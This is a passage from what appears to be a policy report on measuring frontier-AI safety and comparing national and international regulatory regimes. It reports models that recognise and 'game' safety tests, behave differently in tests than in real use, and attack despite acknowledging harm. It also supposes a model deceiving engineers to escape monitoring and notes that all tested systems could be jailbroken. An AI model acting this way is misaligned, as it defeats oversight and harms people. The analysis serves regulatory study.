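The 3/*n* rule assumes that tests resemble real use, that the trials are independent, that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and that the model in use is the one that was tested. These assumptions can be close enough to the truth for common, minor errors, but they mostly fail for rare catastrophes and deliberate misuse.

Small differences between tests and real use can matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes of wording. For everyday errors, a developer can reduce this problem by drawing its test questions from real conversations. That doesn't work for a situation that has never happened, such as a model helping to run a power grid during a war, and a larger sample of the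 same kind of conversations doesn't help. Britain's AISI cautions that its sabotage tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

Trials are not independent when many of them are versions of the same one. A tester might produce 300,000 trials by rewording each of 1,000 scenarios 300 times. If the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, the tester has only about 1,000 independent results, and the bound is 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times weaker than 300,000 independent trials would give. Failures in real use can also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. An average of ten failures a day over a year could mean 3,650 failures on the day a dangerous prompt spreads online and none on any other day.

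Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute had tested by late 2025 could still be bypassed in some way. Even if a weakness affects only one in a billion ordinary requests, someone who finds it can use it every time and tell others. Measuring how much time and skill an attacker needs is therefore more informative than measuring how often a random request gets through.

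The system may also have changed since it was tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the name of an online model refers to a changing combination of weights, instructions, filters and hardware. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still held.

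Ristea and Mavroudis then studied a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' responses to indicate changes in the underlying system. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and found that none of the names, including dated versions, reliably referred to one fixed system. Many of the changes may have been harmless, but an outsider had no good way to tell. The researchers suggest either cryptographic proof from the developer's own servers or regular outside probing to recognise a system by its behaviour. A safety certificate would probably need a check of this kind to apply to a particular system rather than just a name.

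### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models now often notice that they may be in a test. 凤凰网 reported that in 96% of runs of one of the British institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese models catching up with American ones in this respect within months.

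A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. But if it sometimes behaves differently, running more trials will not correct the error, because they will have the same bias. If a cautious regulator counted only the trials in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test, then at the 96% rate, 300,000 clean trials would shrink to 12,000. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. At a million uses a day, that would allow 250 failures instead of ten. Even this bound might be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

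*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised its score substantially if the description was right and lowered it substantially if it was wrong. A pass mark would therefore partly measure how well a model guessed the test's purpose.

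A regulator would not know whether a given pass mark was too lenient or too strict, but a bad result still deserves attention. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the British institute's own incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even when, asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A regulator could reasonably count a serious failure heavily against a model while giving less weight to a clean result.

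### A proposal for statistical certification

In April 2026 Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed a way to certify AI systems against a numerical limit. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. They compare this to a speed limit. Some people die even when everyone obeys it, and society accepts those deaths in return for being able to travel.

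The second stage estimates the system's failure rate. For software that recognises pedestrians, it would work like this:

1. Take a picture that the software classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
3. For each copy, record how confident the software is in its best wrong answer.
4. Fit a bell curve (a normal distribution) to those scores, and use its tail to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
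5. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the final figure is no higher than the authority's limit. The tester doesn't need access to the software's internal workings, and anyone with the same inputs and limit can repeat the check.

The method estimates failures too rare to appear in the sample by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. This assumption often fails for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores frequently failed the statistical check for a bell curve, even after a standard correction. Levy and Perl accept that the method cannot formally certify a system in that case. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the curve fits, or counting every possibility, which is impractical for large models.

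The main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a figure borrowed from aviation. It is a worked illustration, with no measurements from a real car. The experimental support comes from earlier studies. On small networks of about 300 artificial neurons, used to help aircraft avoid collisions, the method's estimates came within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. In the experiment with typing errors, the method estimated that a language model would withstand 94.44% of them, and the true figure was 94.61%.

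That is an accurate estimate for a system that fails about 5% of the time, but it does not show that the method works for one that fails once in a billion. The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. It comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, and the margin has to be smaller than the limit itself. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the formula requires

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

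A computer checking a million pictures a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, and a better one would reduce the number. But the direct method in the table would still take billions of trials.

The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and random sampling can miss a narrow but disastrous weakness. These gaps include most of what worries people about frontier models. The method seems much better suited to a brake or a system that reads X-rays, whose inputs an engineer can describe.

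The first stage is useful even without the second. It would require a public authority to set the limit before anyone tests the system, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves that choice to the developer. A regulator could adopt this division of labour with a different method of measurement.

### Acting on imperfect measures

Regulators in other fields often act on measures they know are poor. To set a safe daily intake for a food additive, toxicologists typically find the largest dose that does no visible harm to laboratory animals and divide it by 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5. These factors are rough, but they have protected people reasonably well, and few would prefer to have no limits on additives.

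An AI regulator could likewise demand a wide margin. If it was willing to tolerate one failure in 10,000 uses, it could require developers to show fewer than one in 100,000 in tests. This would allow for models that fail up to ten times as often in real use as in tests. But to choose the margin, the regulator would need to know roughly how large that gap can be. Toxicologists have compared animals and people for many decades, while Hsu and Arnesen describe OpenAI as only starting to track the gap between tests and real use. If several developers published such figures for each new model, a regulator would have some basis for choosing a margin, at least for failures that occur often enough to measure.

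Other regulators also monitor products after approving them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests remain necessary but should no longer be the main form of control. It recommends more emphasis on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing their authorisation.

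Staged release solves part of the statistical problem. If a model would eventually get a million uses a day, its developer could start with 1% of them, which is 10,000 a day or 300,000 in a month. Because these trials are real use, the model is less likely to treat them as a test. If the developer saw no failures in that month, it would have fairly good evidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000, provided that it noticed every failure and that the first users were typical.

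Releasing a model in stages and counting its failures works well for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It works badly for catastrophes, because the first failure counted could be the disaster itself. Some failures are also hard to detect, since a person who gets help with a weapon will not report it. A developer cannot stage a release after publishing a model's weights, and staging does not help if the harm happens inside the laboratory before any release.

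The comparison with other fields is therefore a good argument for requiring tests now and stopping models that do badly in them. Waiting for a perfect measure would let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and most of them have not stated a level. The comparison is a much weaker argument for treating a pass as proof that the risk of catastrophe is below some figure. Food regulators who wrongly approve an additive can withdraw it after a few people fall ill, but a regulator of the most dangerous AI capabilities may not have that room for error.

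## Whether the regimes can be ranked

Even without a good measure of how safe a model is, it should be possible to compare what different regimes require of its developer. One way is to imagine the same events under each regime.

### One developer under nine regimes

Suppose a developer called Rowan, with annual revenue of $2 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every compute threshold in these laws. Before release, Rowan's testers find that the model gives beginners real help with a biological weapon. Rowan's staff are already using the model inside the company, and an intruder takes over an employee's account and copies the weights. The theft hurts nobody at first.

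Rowan wants to release the model everywhere and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The scenario is set in early 2028, when every duty enacted by December 2026 should apply, and assumes that no law changes before then. The table covers only rules about AI, so it leaves out general laws on weapons, export controls and data breaches.

| Regime | Duties before or at release | Report on the stolen weights | Who checks | Can anyone stop the release? |
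|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce the risk; finish the safety framework two weeks before release; send a full report by release | Within 5 days, if the Act covers models before release | AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | Rowan needs no approval, but the AI Office can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California | Follow its own framework; publish a summary of its risk assessments by release | None unless someone dies or is injured, then 15 days | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | No |
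| New York | As in California, plus a current registration | None unless someone dies or is injured, then 72 hours | A state office; the attorney general can sue | Not on safety grounds |
| Illinois | As in California | As in New York | A yearly auditor, who checks compliance but not safety | No |
| US federal government | None; the voluntary review concerns hacking | None | CAISSI, if Rowan agrees | No |
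| Britain | None | None | AI Security Institute, if Rowan agrees | No |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before a public launch | Within hours, if the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity incident | Provincial and national internet regulators | Yes, by refusing registration, but no required test covers biological weapons |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce the risk and report to the science ministry, if the model meets the Act's other criteria | None under the AI Basic Act | Science ministry | The ministry can order Rowan to correct a violation, but no set level of danger rules out a release |
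| Singapore | None | None | Nobody, unless Rowan uses the voluntary tests | No |

The theft is arguably more urgent than the release, because the thief can use the model without any safeguards Rowan adds later. Yet none of the three American states would require Rowan to report the theft. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", and Illinois uses the same definition. If someone followed the stolen model's instructions six months later and injured a neighbour, Rowan's duty to report would begin then.

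Rowan would have more trouble hiding its biological findings. California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about that risk. But Rowan could redact details to protect public safety and wait until the day it released the model to publish the summary.

For a company of Rowan's size, the EU's maximum fine would be $60 million. California's maximum for one violation would be 0.05% of revenue, and South Korea's would be 0.001%.

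Although one case can reveal a gap in a law, it can't establish which law is strictest overall, because a different incident would change the table. If the model had deceived Rowan's engineers to escape their monitoring and made a catastrophe materially more likely, the three states would require a report even if nobody was hurt.

### When one regime is clearly stricter

A more general test is to compare two regimes on each of the eight requirements. If one is at least as strict on all eight and stricter on at least one, it "dominates" the other. Giving some requirements more weight than others cannot reverse that order.

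Nine regimes make 36 pairs. The US federal government, Britain and Singapore do not require frontier developers to do anything about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so each of the other six regimes dominates all three, which settles 18 pairs. The three voluntary regimes tie with one another, which settles three more.

The remaining 15 pairs are between regimes with binding rules. At most three of these satisfy the test:

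| Pair | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and California | Illinois dominates from 2028 | Illinois adds an audit, a shorter reporting deadline and larger repeat fines |
| New York and California | New York very nearly dominates | New York has a shorter deadline and an office that can write rules, but exempts some universities |
| European Union and South Korea | The EU probably dominates | The EU has a lower compute threshold, larger fines and more detailed rules on evidence |
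| New York and Illinois | Probably neither | New York relies more on rule-making by officials, and Illinois on auditors |
| European Union and California | Neither | The EU is stricter on most requirements, but California more clearly covers internal use |
| European Union and China | Neither | China requires approval before launch, while the EU requires developers to address weapons risks |

The New York and California laws are so similar that their ranking depends on small details. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that they have identical scopes, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. One exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. This exemption matters little in practice, because few universities could afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but strictly speaking it prevents New York's law from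 dominating California's.

New York is equal or slightly stricter on most other points. It requires developers to describe their precautions "in detail", and its officials must agree before a developer can submit summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than quarterly, while California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. However, SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the RAISE Act has no matching section, so anyone who considers whistleblowers part of the independent check could reasonably put California ahead on that requirement.

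Whether Illinois's law dominates California's depends on the date. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois framework and audit duties begin in 2028, a year after other parts of the law take effect. During 2027, Illinois will have a shorter reporting deadline than California but won't yet require a framework, so neither law will dominate the other. From 2028, Illinois's law will dominate unless one counts the nonbinding recommendations for updating the law that California's Department of Technology must make each year.

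The comparison between the EU and California depends on whether it includes the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. On the EU side, only the Code lists four risks that signatories must assess and sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. If the Code is excluded, California's statute defines the worst harms more precisely than the EU's remaining rules, in the AI Act, do.

Dominance is a demanding test, but it can still give strange results, because it compares only what the rules require. California dominates Britain even though California has no inspectors for frontier models. If Rowan cooperated with both governments, British officials would be much more likely than Californian ones to examine its model's biological abilities.

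### Why a single score depends on weights

A league table avoids all these undecided pairs by adding up scores. Suppose regimes X and Y each get a score from 1 to 3 on two requirements, such as evidence and power to stop. X scores (3, 1) and Y scores (1, 3). The total S is a weighted sum:

S = *w*₁ × (first score) + *w*₂ × (second score), where *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, X gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and Y gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, X gets 1.8 and Y gets 2.2. The laws are the same in both calculations, so the ranking reverses only because the judgement about what matters has changed.

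A regime that is at least as strong as another on every requirement, and stronger on at least one, ranks higher under any set of positive weights. But if each regime leads on some requirement, an author can make either one rank first by putting almost all the weight on a requirement where it leads. A ranking of two such regimes therefore partly reflects the author's priorities.

Some rankings, however, are harder to reverse than others. Purely for illustration, the EU might score 3 for its treatment of catastrophic harms and 2 for its power to stop a release, while China scores 1 and 3. The EU then leads whether catastrophic harms get 0.6 or 0.4 of the weight. China overtakes it only when the power to stop a release gets more than two-thirds of the weight. A league table should report these turning points so that readers can decide whether they would ever choose such weights.

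A score of 3 also means only "better than 2", and the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. With equal weights, regimes scoring (3, 1) and (2, 2) both average 2. Scoring the top level as 4 instead of 3 raises the first regime's average to 2.5 and puts it ahead, even though no judgement about either law has changed.

The choice of criteria has a similar effect. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. The principles include data stewardship, which has little to do with a law about catastrophes. A low score against such criteria does not show that the law handles its own subject badly, though a critic could fairly say that it should have covered more.

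### A framework for scoring national policy

In August 2026 two research teams published more systematic ways to compare regimes. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring system and considers how it would apply to the EU and seven countries, including the United States, China, Britain, South Korea and Singapore.

Their system scores a country's whole portfolio of official policies, since a government could otherwise submit its best law and ignore the gaps elsewhere. An evaluator would work roughly as follows:

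1. List every official policy in force or adopted by a fixed date.
2. Score the portfolio from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive) on the parts of 25 criteria, citing a provision for each score.
3. Mark an item "not scorable" if the search cannot settle whether a provision exists.
4. Average the scores within five categories, then combine the categories, giving each one 20% of the total by default.

At least two people would score each portfolio independently and record how far they agreed before discussing their differences. These precautions address many of the weaknesses of an ordinary league table. For instance, China would not automatically get the lowest score if its guidance was hard to find or translate.

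The system has not yet produced a ranking, because Prabhakar and colleagues leave scoring complete portfolios to later work. They illustrate how one small item, legal force, would be scored for a few AI-specific instruments. The AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, and Singapore's main governance framework, which is voluntary, would get a 2.

That three-point gap would make remarkably little difference to the total. Legal force is one of at least four items under the criterion of enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category. With the default weights, it accounts for at most

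0.20 × 1/6 × 1/4 ≈ 0.8%

of the total score. A gap of three points on this item would therefore change the overall result by no more than 0.025 on a five-point scale. Other items would also pick up differences in enforcement, but someone who cares mainly about binding rules would need quite different weights.

The default weights for safety and economic benefit are also equal. If two countries had the same scores in the other three categories, one with a 5 for safety and a 1 for economic benefit would tie with one with a 1 for safety and a 5 for economic benefit. Prabhakar and colleagues anticipate this and recommend reading the category results before the total. They also require anyone using other weights to declare them in advance and publish the default result too.

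A country's score also depends on which jurisdictions are counted. The system leaves out state and local laws unless the evaluator declares otherwise, so the default American score would exclude the laws of California, New York and Illinois. That is reasonable for judging federal policy, but it would badly understate the duties American developers face.

### A map of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts and classifies individual provisions without calculating an overall score. Its sample covers places that have influence over AI but no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, South Korea, Singapore, Japan, India and Brazil. It leaves out the United States and China.

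The researchers read official documents published by 30 July 2026 and looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a thorough search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents.

Governments addressed the same subjects, but their provisions varied widely in force. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six were binding, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Many provisions named a test without defining what counted as passing.

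Incident reporting was weaker still. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, and 19 of the 27 existing provisions specified no consequence for failing to report. In Rowan's case, the EU would be the only one of these 20 jurisdictions with a binding rule in force that requires a model developer to report serious AI incidents. South Korea was consulting on a further notice for the most capable systems when the study appeared, so its row in Rowan's table could change by 2028.

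Counting provisions would be a poor way to rank these regimes. Britain has 44 provisions in the dataset and Australia 45, more than twice India's 20, but none of Britain's obliges a frontier developer to assess, test or report on a model. Schwab and colleagues warn that their counts measure how much a government has written, not how strong the duties it imposes are.

They also acknowledge a bias in their method. They built their definitions partly from the AI Act, which partly explains why the EU's regime appears the most complete. They tried to reduce this bias, for instance by setting a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does, but a team that started from China's content rules might have reached very different results.

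The study is also inconsistent about South Korea. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's Act as such a duty. If one team can classify the same law in two ways, a difference of a point or two between countries' scores is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

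Both studies measure what governments have written, not whether anyone obeys or whether harm has fallen. Even the "effectiveness and feasibility" category used by Prabhakar and colleagues covers things like funding and clear responsibilities, before any results are known.

### Strictness, enforcement and effect

A ranking should specify whether it concerns a regime's text, how officials apply it, or how much it reduces harm.

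Most of the texts are public, so there is plenty of evidence about strictness on paper, but even this evidence can mislead. Japan has no binding law in the mapping study's dataset, but an expert on the country told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". They comply largely because of government purchasing and official pressure, so a score based on legal force would probably underrate Japan.

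There is much less evidence about enforcement. By early December 2026, no fine or recall had been announced under the EU's frontier rules, and the American state laws and South Korea's Act are either new or not yet in force. New York's first annual report is not due until 2028. China has more experience enforcing its content rules, but Prabhakar and colleagues note that the amount of public information about enforcement there varies by sector.

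The available figures on enforcement mostly cover which bodies have enforcement powers, rather than how often they use them. Schwab and colleagues found 31 public bodies created specifically for AI. Only four had enforcement powers, and one of those existed only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but the EU's AI Office was the only one that could act on its findings. The EU is therefore better equipped to enforce its rules than most jurisdictions in the sample, but these figures don't show how often the office will do so.

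Later figures on fines will also be hard to interpret. A regulator that imposes no fines might have deterred companies from breaking the rules, or it might never have checked for violations. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many models officials examined, what they found, and what the developers did about it.

There is almost no evidence about which regime reduces harm most. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by about 55%, but more people were using AI, and journalists may have reported more incidents. The figures also don't show what would have happened under different laws.

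Comparing countries' incident counts could even make a successful law look harmful. Suppose countries C and D each have 100 incidents a year. C has no reporting law, so officials hear about only 10% of its incidents, or ten. D passes a strict law that halves its incidents to 50 and ensures that officials hear about 60% of them. D now records 30 incidents, three times as many as C, even though it has half as many.

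Catastrophes create the opposite problem, because they are too rare for a count to be informative. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. A law that halved the yearly risk would raise this to about 95%, so ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

A fair comparison group is also hard to find, since companies sell the same models in many countries. If an EU rule made Rowan's model safer everywhere, comparing Europe with Britain would not reveal the law's effect, because the model would be safer in both places.

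There is better evidence of small, direct effects, and some of it comes from regimes with little or no legal force. OpenAI, for example, quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent after a voluntary test by the American government. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial websites in Chile now identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, though companies resisted at first. Two cases are too few to rank the regimes, but regulators could collect many more by recording each time a test or an official question led a developer to repair a fault, add a safeguard or delay a release.

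## Attempts to agree common criteria across borders

Governments could avoid much of the argument over rankings by agreeing on what a regime must contain. In the autumn of 2026, leaders, ministers and companies signed several texts on AI, and Britain proposed another. The texts differ widely in what their supporters are expected to do.

### Four forms of agreement

Suppose several countries want to agree on what a developer must do when someone steals a model's weights.

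Governments could adopt a shared principle, for instance that developers should report thefts promptly. Each government would then decide what "promptly" means and whether to pass a law.

A common floor is a minimum that every country must meet and may exceed. If the floor required a report within 15 days, the EU could keep the five-day deadline in its Code of Practice, but Britain would need a new law. Bank regulators use a common floor. In 1988 the Basel Committee set a bank's minimum capital at 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and some countries require more.

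Under equivalence, one country accepts compliance with another's rule in place of its own. A developer that had reported a theft to the EU's AI Office would not have to report it again to South Korea. South Korean officials would depend on the AI Office to notice a late report, and would probably want a copy of the report.

The most demanding form of agreement is a single rule with an international body to verify compliance. Every country would use the same deadline for reporting thefts, and inspectors could search a developer's records for any it had not reported. Similarly, states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it.

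| Form | What a state gives up | Attempts for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Very little | Bletchley Declaration; G20 ministerial statement; Dumfries House Principles, which come from companies |
| Common floor | The freedom to have a weaker rule | Paris Declaration and proposed Manchester Compact, though neither contains a minimum yet |
| Equivalence | Its own check on some developers | Clauses in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, for federal standards only |
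| Single rule with verification | The freedom to change the rule alone, and some secrecy | A suggestion in the September 2026 call by 21 countries |

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China, which have not both signed any later safety text of comparable ambition, but the declaration required nothing specific of either country.

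At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Because each company chose its own thresholds, these promises set a common minimum for what companies would publish more than for how safe their models would be. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign their statement.

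The United States and Britain then refused to sign the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The discussion also moved to the United Nations, which held a Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. According to the EU's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), this was the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss governing AI.

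### The call by 21 countries

On 21 September 2026, after the summer's intrusions, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published a one-page appeal. The text and names are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By the next day there were 21 countries, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported. The signatories made three requests:

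- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

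The word "mandatory" appears in the leaders' request to companies, and the governments did not promise to pass laws requiring tests. Singapore's prime minister signed, for example, although Singapore requires no such tests. A developer could require its own staff to test every model and argue that it had done what the leaders asked. Newspapers could still fairly describe the request as a call for compulsory tests.

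The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build most frontier models. Several signatories can set terms for selling a model, and the Commission can already enforce the AI Act. But an international institution could not verify what happens inside an American or Chinese laboratory unless those governments let its inspectors in.

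### The Paris Declaration

Some of the missing countries signed a different text seven weeks later, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories are nine governments, including France, Japan and Britain, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

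Negotiators were apparently still editing the text as governments joined. Six governments had joined an earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which called for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The later version added verification to that list.

The declaration makes more practical commitments than the September call. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to create a public repository. If they do so, outsiders could compare two institutes' results on the same model, which would be a step towards a gold standard in the reference sense.

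Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also saw value in sharing information about "precursor signals of serious harm". That would naturally include an escape from a test environment, a kind of event that California's reporting law did not cover.

Other promises are easier to satisfy. The signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that each country's own authorities have established or recognised. A developer in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories have therefore promised to develop common minimum standards, but have not yet decided how strict these should be.

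### The G20 and national sovereignty

The G20 includes the largest economies, among them the United States, China and the EU. It cannot compel its members, but Stan (2026) notes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that governments later cite its language when they act at home.

Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would urge them not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan reported that Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

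The result was closer to the American position. The G20 ministers urged each country to write its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over how it governs new technologies, though they left room for international discussions. Their seven-page statement does not mention frontier models or loss of control. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick celebrated "a historic moment of unity", but the members could agree easily because none had to change its laws.

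Part of the statement could still help with common criteria. The ministers want to use AI to compare standards and test data between trading partners, so that companies do not have to repeat the same tests in each market. They also encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI". Trade officials might agree on test methods this way, even if their governments reject a common regulator.

The ministers also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumer choice is a reasonable way to select a model that writes good software, but it does not work for catastrophic risks, because most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers. A customer might even prefer a model that refuses less.

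Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice-minister of commerce at the same meeting, supported the United Nations as the main channel for setting AI standards. So the United States and China could agree on a statement about sovereignty while disagreeing about who, if anyone, should write international rules.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach a more ambitious agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its expertise and its relationships with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

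On 30 November Burnham gave the plan more content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the proposed Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
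4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrails on openness and independent experts correspond to parts of a benchmark regime. The promise that people can "step in" sounds like a power to stop a model, but it is unclear whether a government or only the developer would have that power. The list does not define which models it covers, how much risk is acceptable, or what happens to a developer that breaks the rules. An opening proposal can leave these details to negotiators, but the details will determine whether the Compact becomes a floor or another set of principles. For example, "quick to report incidents" is a principle that would become a floor if it specified which incidents developers must report and within how many days.

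The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in December. The institute's October list of voluntary practices, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), shows its thinking up to then. The institute hopes its work with industry on these practices could later inform formal technical standards. It also observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Standards based on this work might therefore cover training and internal use, which many existing laws handle badly.

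Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could reduce the Compact to vague language. President Trump has acknowledged some of AI's risks, but Stanciuc reports that he called warnings of existential risk a "HOAX".

Britain would also have to change its own practice. Its government rejects compulsory tests before release, so it can hardly ask other countries to accept them as a minimum standard. A minimum standard for incident reports would be easier to defend, although Parliament would have to pass a law for Britain to meet it.

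### The companies' principles

The Dumfries House Principles are the least demanding of the autumn's texts. King Charles brought AI executives together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, helped them continue the work. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed.

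King Charles's AI summit produced ten principles, which Constantin (2026) reported on 4 December in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for "prudence at the frontier". According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they also call for humans to keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

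The Ditchley Foundation does not intend the principles to prescribe a regulatory system. An inspector would need something more definite, because two prudent people can disagree about whether to release a model. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that engineers would need, among other things, to know who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, to test and monitor the system as it changes, and to be able to intervene when something goes wrong.

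Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon took part in this work but are not on the published list of signatories to the Paris Declaration. They may have had many reasons, but companies are plausibly more willing to join when a text commits them to less.

### What the institutes learned by testing together

Government testers have made more progress on common criteria than these texts suggest, because they have tried to run the same tests. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network. It has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, and Britain's institute coordinates it.

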